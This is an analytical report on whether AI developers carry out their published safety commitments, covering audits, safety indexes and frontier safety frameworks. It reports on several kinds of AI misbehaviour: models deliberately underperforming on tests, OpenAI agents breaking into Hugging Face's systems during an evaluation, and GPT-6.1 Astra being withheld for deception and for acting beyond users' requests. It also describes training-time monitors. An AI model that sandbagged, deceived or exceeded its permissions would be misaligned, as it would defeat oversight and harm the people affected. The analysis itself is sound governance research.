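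In a report on the business case for AI ethics, IBM, which sells software for AI governance, found that 53% of executives considered their own governing bodies for AI ethics ineffective. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig found that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of jobs in responsible technology in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles in compliance grew. The number of ethics jobs could have stayed the same only if the other roles grew about sixteenfold.

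These interview studies share some weaknesses. People who agree to talk about ethics at work probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and someone whose proposal was rejected may remember the discussion as unfair. Researchers rarely hear from the product managers who rejected the proposals and may have had good reasons. Still, engineers, ethics staff and senior leaders have given similar accounts over six years, despite their different interests.

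### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied organizations whose daily work differs from their policies. In the 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written policies because society expects them. Having these makes an organization look modern and trustworthy, which helps it attract money, staff and approval, whether or not they improve the work.

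The expected structures often get in the way of the work or contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations handle this by decoupling, which means keeping the policy on paper while the work continues as before. Managers avoid close inspection, set vague goals, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. Nobody has to lie, and the people who wrote the policy may believe in it.

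The theory predicts that AI strategies and committees will spread faster than tests and registries, as they have in the companies' public documents. *Walking the Walk* describes policies, practices and outcomes as decoupled, and Vlasceanu's phrase "compliance theatre" expresses a similar idea. But the same pattern would appear if companies were still putting new policies into practice. Many of the policies in the AI Index survey must be new, since the share of organizations without a policy halved between rounds. The average maturity score of 2.3 also corresponds to practices that are still spreading through the organization. Researchers would have to return to the same companies a few years later to tell decoupling from delay.

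Decoupling differs from forgetting and procrastination because it benefits the company that does it. People who forget to take a pill still want to take it, so a reminder helps. People who procrastinate usually expect to suffer for it later. A company with a decoupled policy gains the reputation that the policy brings and avoids the burden of following it, so the arrangement can last for years. Reminders won't help much, because the people who ignore the policy may already know about it. The nearest parallel among individuals comes from the experiments in *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2009), in which people did less to carry out an intention tied to their self-image once others had noticed it.

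Decoupling also falls outside Wieber and colleagues' collective gap, which exists only where members are committed to the goal and able to carry it out. An ethics team that cannot delay a product lacks that ability, and the product team may never have been committed to the goal.

The survey and interview findings therefore belong at different points between recognition and a visible safeguard, and some could belong at more than one.

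| Finding | Break it fits best | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A company waits for regulation to become clearer | No intention formed | Whether it has set a date or condition for deciding |
| Staff leave responsibility to the user | No intention formed | Whether the company has told users what they must do |
| Ethics staff want a safeguard that managers never approve | No intention formed by the company | Whether anyone with authority agreed to it |
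| A test disappears from the schedule before a launch | Intention dropped, or kept but not carried out | Whether someone recorded a decision to skip it |
| Everyone supports a task that nobody owns | Intention kept but not carried out | Whether naming an owner is enough to get it done |
| Daily work ignores a written policy | No real intention formed, or kept but not carried out | Whether managers check, and what they do when they find a breach |
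| Public documents show no impact assessment | Carried out but not visible, or any of the others | Whether the company can produce one on request |

The gap in the AI Index survey between the risks organizations considered relevant and those they were mitigating could come from any of the first three breaks. It is unlikely to come from undisclosed work, because the respondents were insiders who would normally know about it. McKinsey could have narrowed the possibilities by also asking whether the organization had decided to act on each risk.

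One failure fits none of the four breaks. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes policies that organizations do not follow from practices that they carry out faithfully but that do little for their purpose. It argues that the second kind was becoming more common, because outside demands for audits and evaluation made it harder to ignore a policy outright. Suppose a company requires a 40-question ethics form before every release, and every team fills it in on time. The company recognized a risk, formed an intention, carried it out and can show the forms to anyone who asks. An auditor who counted completed forms would find no problem, but if the form has never changed a product, it has not lowered any risk and so is not a safeguard.

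## Audits of what AI developers promised and did

Outside auditors have little evidence beyond what AI developers publish. Several groups have compared developers' promises with the companies' public records, and the groups mostly agree that companies keep some promises fully, others in part and a few hardly at all.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only the companies' own publications, not leaks or press reports. On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI earned the most, with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with 4 (13%).

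Wang and colleagues scored the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, by splitting its wording into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company passed the first question only if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had built these teams' assessments into the steps before a launch. The other 14 companies got a zero on this question.

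As with model weights, a zero means only that the search did not find enough public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so most zeros do not show that a company broke a commitment.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, so it cannot be kept secret as an insider-threat programme can. The eight companies that scored zero for third-party reporting therefore probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Failures of public reporting are even clearer, because the reports have to be public. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations, which the same commitment covers. A few of the other eleven may have had no model within its scope, since the commitments applied only to models more powerful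 than the industry's best at the time or, for later signatories, than the company's own best.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
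| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists Palantir among the eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the table of individual scores gives it all three possible points. The signatories earned 11 of 48 possible points (23%) if Palantir's three are counted and 8 (17%) if they are not. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment either way.

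The watermarking score is high partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the half of the signatories that made no audio or image models. Excluding those 32 points would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%. On weight security, by contrast, a company received a zero if it had little to protect.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that signed two months later, 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the audit cannot show whether signing changed what they did.

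Companies tend to judge themselves more kindly than outside auditors do. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI systems. Neither company was necessarily acting in bad faith, since the commitments never specified what evidence would be enough.

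### Who kept the Seoul promise

The promises that 16 companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets out what the frameworks had to contain. Signatories would name the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They could also change their approach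 later if they publicly explained why.

A company that had not published a framework by the deadline had therefore broken its promise, whatever it was doing in private. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Among the companies that joined the commitments later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax had not.

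In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed the same twelve companies with frameworks and the same six without. Several companies had revised their documents in the meantime.

In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter standard and judged that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what each framework contains, so readers can see how much the count depends on the standard.

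| What counts as keeping the promise | Original signatories that qualify, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Any document of this kind, including those from IBM and Samsung | 12 |
| A framework for severe risks | 10 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 8 |
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |
| Every component, as The Midas Project judged it in February 2025 | 6 |

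Capability thresholds are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Requiring them is slightly stricter than the Seoul promise, which also allowed thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. The last two rows show the same number for different sets of companies because Meta meets only one of the two standards.

All these counts measure what companies wrote. A company that publishes a framework keeps its promise to publish one, but it also makes further promises, such as to test its models and hold back any that cross a threshold. A tracker that checks documents cannot establish whether the company keeps these further promises.

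### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how responsibly companies behave in general, beyond their written promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F.

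| Company | Overall grade | Average score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

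Existential safety was the weakest domain. It concerns whether a company is prepared to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and covers strategy, monitoring of models used internally, and research. No company scored above D+, and six failed. Reviewers gave some credit for technical research but doubted that methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model would be enough to prevent it.

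The institute also concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had begun to speak more openly about existential risk, but that their companies had not produced quantitative safety plans or credible internal monitoring.

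This finding is close to the pattern of recognition without safeguards, but it rests on reviewers' judgement. The index has separate indicators for what leaders say about extreme risks and for how companies engage with proposed laws, but none for the gap between them. A company that takes the risk seriously may also oppose a safety bill because it thinks the bill is badly designed. The finding is better supported where a company has reversed a specific written promise. The reviewers say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did this by weakening their pledges to pause development.

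Reviewers had a good deal of discretion because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and readers cannot see how much the reviewers agreed because the institute kept individual grades confidential. Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between editions, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

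The overall grade also depends on which domains are included. It is a plain average of the six, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. Without existential safety, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, or a B-. Someone who thinks systems beyond human control are a remote prospect could reasonably prefer that figure, but the institute considers planning for them urgent.

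The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. Two of the indicators reflect the institute's own activities or outlook. One records whether a company answered its survey, and the other whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Reviewers could give these indicators little weight, but a company that disagrees with the ban cannot earn credit on the second.

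Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator rewards protections that stop customers from removing a model's safety training, and a company that releases its weights can hardly enforce them. But releasing weights does not explain why Mistral had no safety framework to grade. Mistral promised one at Seoul, and Meta published one even though it also released its main model's weights. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had no published framework either.

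### What happens when companies disclose less

These audits all depend on what companies are willing to publish, and companies seem to have become less willing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main model, including the data and computing power used to build it, its risks and its uses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

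Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Only nine of the indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. The 2025 edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Because of these differences, the average is not a clean measure of change. Even so, six companies also assessed in 2024 scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). Seven companies prepared reports for the researchers, down from 14 the year before.

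The clearest evidence of a retreat is a company no longer publishing information it once did, because changes in scoring rules cannot account for that. AI21 Labs, still one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Less disclosure lowers a company's score in the other audits even if its conduct stays the same. Suppose a developer keeps the same ten safeguards for two years but describes eight of them in the first year and only five in the second. An auditor would record the same drop for a developer that had eight safeguards, described them all, and then abandoned three. The less companies disclose, the harder it is to tell these cases apart, which most benefits a company that is quietly cutting back.

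A company's score also depends on how hard people look and how much the company helps. For six companies that had sent no report, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search for evidence. On average, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the replies and corrections raised the average score by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues also used an AI search tool, which will have missed some evidence, so a few of their zeros are probably mistakes.

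Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, compared with five or six of the 16 in the White House audit. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their index prompted. The comparison is loose because the companies differ and the index used one indicator where the audit used three. Some companies may also have added protections in the meantime. Still, the most likely explanation is that some of the evidence missing in 2024 concerned safeguards that existed but that no one had described.

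### How far the audits agree

The audits rank companies in broadly similar ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both the White House audit and the 2026 safety index, and Anthropic also received The Midas Project's highest grade. Mistral and xAI scored poorly in every audit that included them. The audits also found that companies more readily publish information that helps sell a model than information that might count against it. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published the results at the time. In the White House audit, the equivalent numbers were 16 and five.

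The audits are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. They draw on many of the same company documents, and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the White House audit and the transparency index. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in all of them.

A transparent company can still lack safeguards. IBM had the highest score in the transparency index's history, but it got no points for weight security in the White House audit, and METR's lists include no IBM framework for severe risks. IBM may see little danger in its own models, which are smaller than the leading developers'. Weight security had the worst score of any safeguard in the White House audit, but the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess how much companies invest in this protection, because they rarely disclose the information.

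Vague wording makes scores less reliable and often lowers them. If a commitment does not specify what evidence would satisfy it, a company that has acted may not know what to publish, and scorers have to apply a test the company never agreed to. This happened with the commitment on "empowering" trust and safety teams, where 14 companies fell short. The scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, and named ambiguity as a core reason. In the transparency index, which defines what counts as an answer to each question, two scorers initially disagreed on about 11%.

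But vague wording can also raise scores. When a promise was broad, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that undermined those steps. Twelve companies got the point for advancing safety research. As a result, the commitment with the loosest wording scored 55%, slightly above the overall average.

Taken as a whole, the record doesn't support some critics' claim that AI companies rarely act on the risks they acknowledge. Signatories could show they had done about half of what they promised the White House, and that figure leaves out some work that nobody described. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could show about three quarters. Ten of the sixteen companies at Seoul published a framework roughly on time.

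Five signatories of the White House commitments published safety evaluations, at most six could point to any protection for their model weights, and two had demonstrably empowered their trust and safety teams. These measures cost money, expose a company to criticism or give someone the standing to object to a launch. The audits also cover only companies that volunteered to make promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek, among the lowest scorers in the safety index, did not sign at Seoul, so the signatories' record is probably better than that of the industry as a whole.

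## AI safety frameworks as if-then plans

Most frontier safety frameworks tie a response to a cue, as a person's if-then plan does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the common form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying the model's release or development if necessary. Companies have acted on several such commitments, but they have also withdrawn or loosened some of the most demanding ones, in at least one case before the commitment had been tested.

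### What a framework contains

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. If the model could give a novice a substantial chance of success, the developer would release it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice. It would also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both would neither release nor keep the model. Karnofsky thought if-then plans could win over people who disagree about how close the danger is, because those who expect it to be far off would be agreeing to little more than running tests.

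OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
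| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Improves itself without people, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must protect a High model's weights during development and, where the risk is misuse, have safeguards working before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by being able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's planned response is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

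### Where the likeness breaks down

If-then plans help individuals because the cue is easy to notice and the response starts almost automatically, but safety frameworks lack both features.

Developers cannot directly observe whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they infer it from tests. Most tests are easier than the dangerous task, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky (2024) explained this problem, and Anthropic later ran into it. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy, it explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous,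 and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is if the testers prompt it badly or the model deliberately underperforms.

Developers have responded by making the cue easier to meet. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has had to make a positive case since October 2024 that a model is well below a threshold. If it cannot, it applies the stricter safeguards. This is cautious, but someone at the company still has to judge how much doubt should trigger those safeguards.

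Carrying out the response that a safety framework calls for also takes far more work than filing an incident report. Filters that stop a model from helping with weapons take months to build, so a company that started only when the cue appeared would have them months late. Frameworks therefore work partly as deadlines. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next threshold. Planning backward from a deadline is a useful way to organize a company, but it differs from the automatic response to a cue that psychologists have measured in individuals.

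Companies cannot form a habit of responding to these cues because thresholds come up rarely, so people have to start the response deliberately each time. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The cue therefore leads to a decision, but the main point of an if-then plan is to make that decision beforehand.

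A monitoring rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 comes much closer to the psychologists' version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that watches the company's models during training and alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The cue is an alarm, the rule names the people who must respond, and they can do so at once.

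Finally, a company can rewrite its own plan. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company issued five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, and a further update on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes corrected mistakes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it concluded that the ability did not warrant them at that level. Revision lets a company fix such errors, but the company also decides what counts as an error, even when it finds the rule too expensive to follow.

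### Thresholds that led to safeguards

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, the third of which, ASL-3, is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who are not backed by a state. The company began work on ASL-3 early, when its most capable model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, but Anthropic expected that a later model might (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not yet determined whether the model required them (Anthropic, *Activating ASL3 protections*). The safeguards included filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, as well as stronger protection for the model's weights.

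This is a clear case of a company carrying out its plan. In its own later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards had proved feasible, that the burden on its operations was reasonable, and that the policy had pushed it to develop better filters. A post published the day news of the release broke, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating from its promises even as it triggered its first major threshold.

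OpenAI handled biological risk similarly. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and security controls, and help from outside experts, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, as High in biology. The product's safety documentation described this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies responded to a disputed cue by assuming the model had met it.

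Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach a Critical threshold, was a harder test in 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold.

OpenAI took more than three weeks to establish that Astra was Critical. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the answers may have been in the training data. It built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI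 had restarted the large training run four days earlier. Astra came out on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first warning. At first, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra, running smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Its framework allows development to go on once the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI evidently believed that its new controls did. It published some evidence for the safeguards, including that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its restrictions on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the previous model. But the company itself wrote the standard and judged that it had met it.

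The framework was also not the only reason for the slowdown. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The cue for this pause was an accident that had already happened and was not on any list of thresholds. Political pressure may have mattered too. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slower pace just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down.

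### A release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

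Withholding a flagship model in a competitive market is costly, so this is better evidence of commitment than a published document. However, it does not show that a threshold worked, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. The framework also requires OpenAI to show that its safeguards hold up if a model with High or Critical abilities tends to undermine them, for instance by deceiving people. That rule may have contributed to the decision. OpenAI explained what the model had done wrong but described the standard it missed only as a "bar", so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether the next model met the same standard. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

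The public learned of the decision because *The Wall Street Journal* reported it and OpenAI confirmed the report. Companies may have held back other models without anyone outside knowing.

### Pledges to pause that companies rewrote

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

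The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". It promises to delay a model in only two cases. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

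Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been reached, and governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable attackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

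Apart from these practical problems, Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it dropped the pledge before ever having to pause.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic who replied on LessWrong disputed that this was only an impression, saying that Anthropic staff had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times and had contrasted it with vaguer promises that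 they would not defend. Both accounts can be true, because the text allowed revision but people relied on what the staff told them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

OpenAI's changes are harder to classify. Its original framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, let the company deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI release a High or Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules are more alike than they look from their labels, because the old one also measured risk after safeguards. OpenAI has now released Astra, a model at its highest threshold, which makes the new rule look weaker, but Astra might have passed the old rule too if its safeguards worked well enough. Both rules depend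 on who judges the safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Two other changes were clearer retreats. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as the company no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework*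 (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's later revision, but OpenAI again judges whether it has met them.

The evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. Google DeepMind's 2024 promise, as Karnofsky quotes it, already allowed an alternative to pausing. If safeguards were not ready when a model reached a threshold, the company would either put the work on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. Meta's promise was firmer. Its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, committed the company to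 stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. If Meta has weakened that clause, it probably did so in the first half of 2026, since the reviewers' evidence ended in early June.

### A pledge with no cue

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, which means making them behave as intended. A new team would lead the work, which was to take four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

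This pledge is more specific than most voluntary commitments because it includes a quantity and a period. But it did not specify what event would release the computing power or who had to hand it over. On any given day, a product team with an upcoming launch could make a more urgent case for the same chips. A version with a cue might have read, "When we allocate computing power each quarter, we will assign the alignment team's share before considering other requests." OpenAI could also have argued that most of the computing power was not yet due when it dissolved the team, because only ten of the 48 months had passed.

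A cue might not have been enough, because the company's leaders could have ignored a quarterly rule as easily as an annual one if they had come to prefer other uses for the chips. Still, OpenAI's 2026 monitoring shows that a well-placed cue can help. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools in its more capable models, so it has to pay for the monitoring whenever it does that work. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which matches the earlier commitment's 20% only by coincidence.

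### Dropped or not carried out

These cases can be sorted by what happened to the intention.

| Case | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2025 | Safeguards in place before the company was sure it needed them | Carried out |
| OpenAI and biology, 2025 | High safeguards applied as a precaution | Carried out |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Some development paused, then release with new safeguards | Carried out, by the company's own standard |
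| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release cancelled after safety tests | Carried out, and public only after a press report |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Removed before any pause was due | Intention dropped |
| OpenAI's thresholds for persuasion, 2025 | Moved out of the framework | Intention dropped, with other measures in its place |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Requirements may change if a competitor's do | Intention made conditional |
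| Google DeepMind's and Meta's pause pledges | Weakened, according to the index's reviewers | Probably dropped, in whole or in part |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023 | Computing power reportedly never provided | Not carried out, then dropped with the team |

Only the 20% pledge looks like the intention–behaviour gap that psychologists study, and even there the refusals may mean that leaders had changed their minds. In the other cases, the companies announced that they had changed their plans, so reminders or better-worded cues would not have prevented the failures. This count probably understates how often companies fail to carry out a plan, because the public can see a rewritten document but usually learns of a neglected task only if an employee talks.

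The companies carried out their plans mostly where one company could afford the safeguards on its own. Anthropic said it had met the ASL-3 requirements at a reasonable cost but might be unable to meet those of higher levels without other companies and governments.

### When each developer waits for the other

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on what the company expects its rivals to do. A simple game shows when such an argument holds. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as delaying a model until its weights are secure. The numbers are invented and rate how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and safety.

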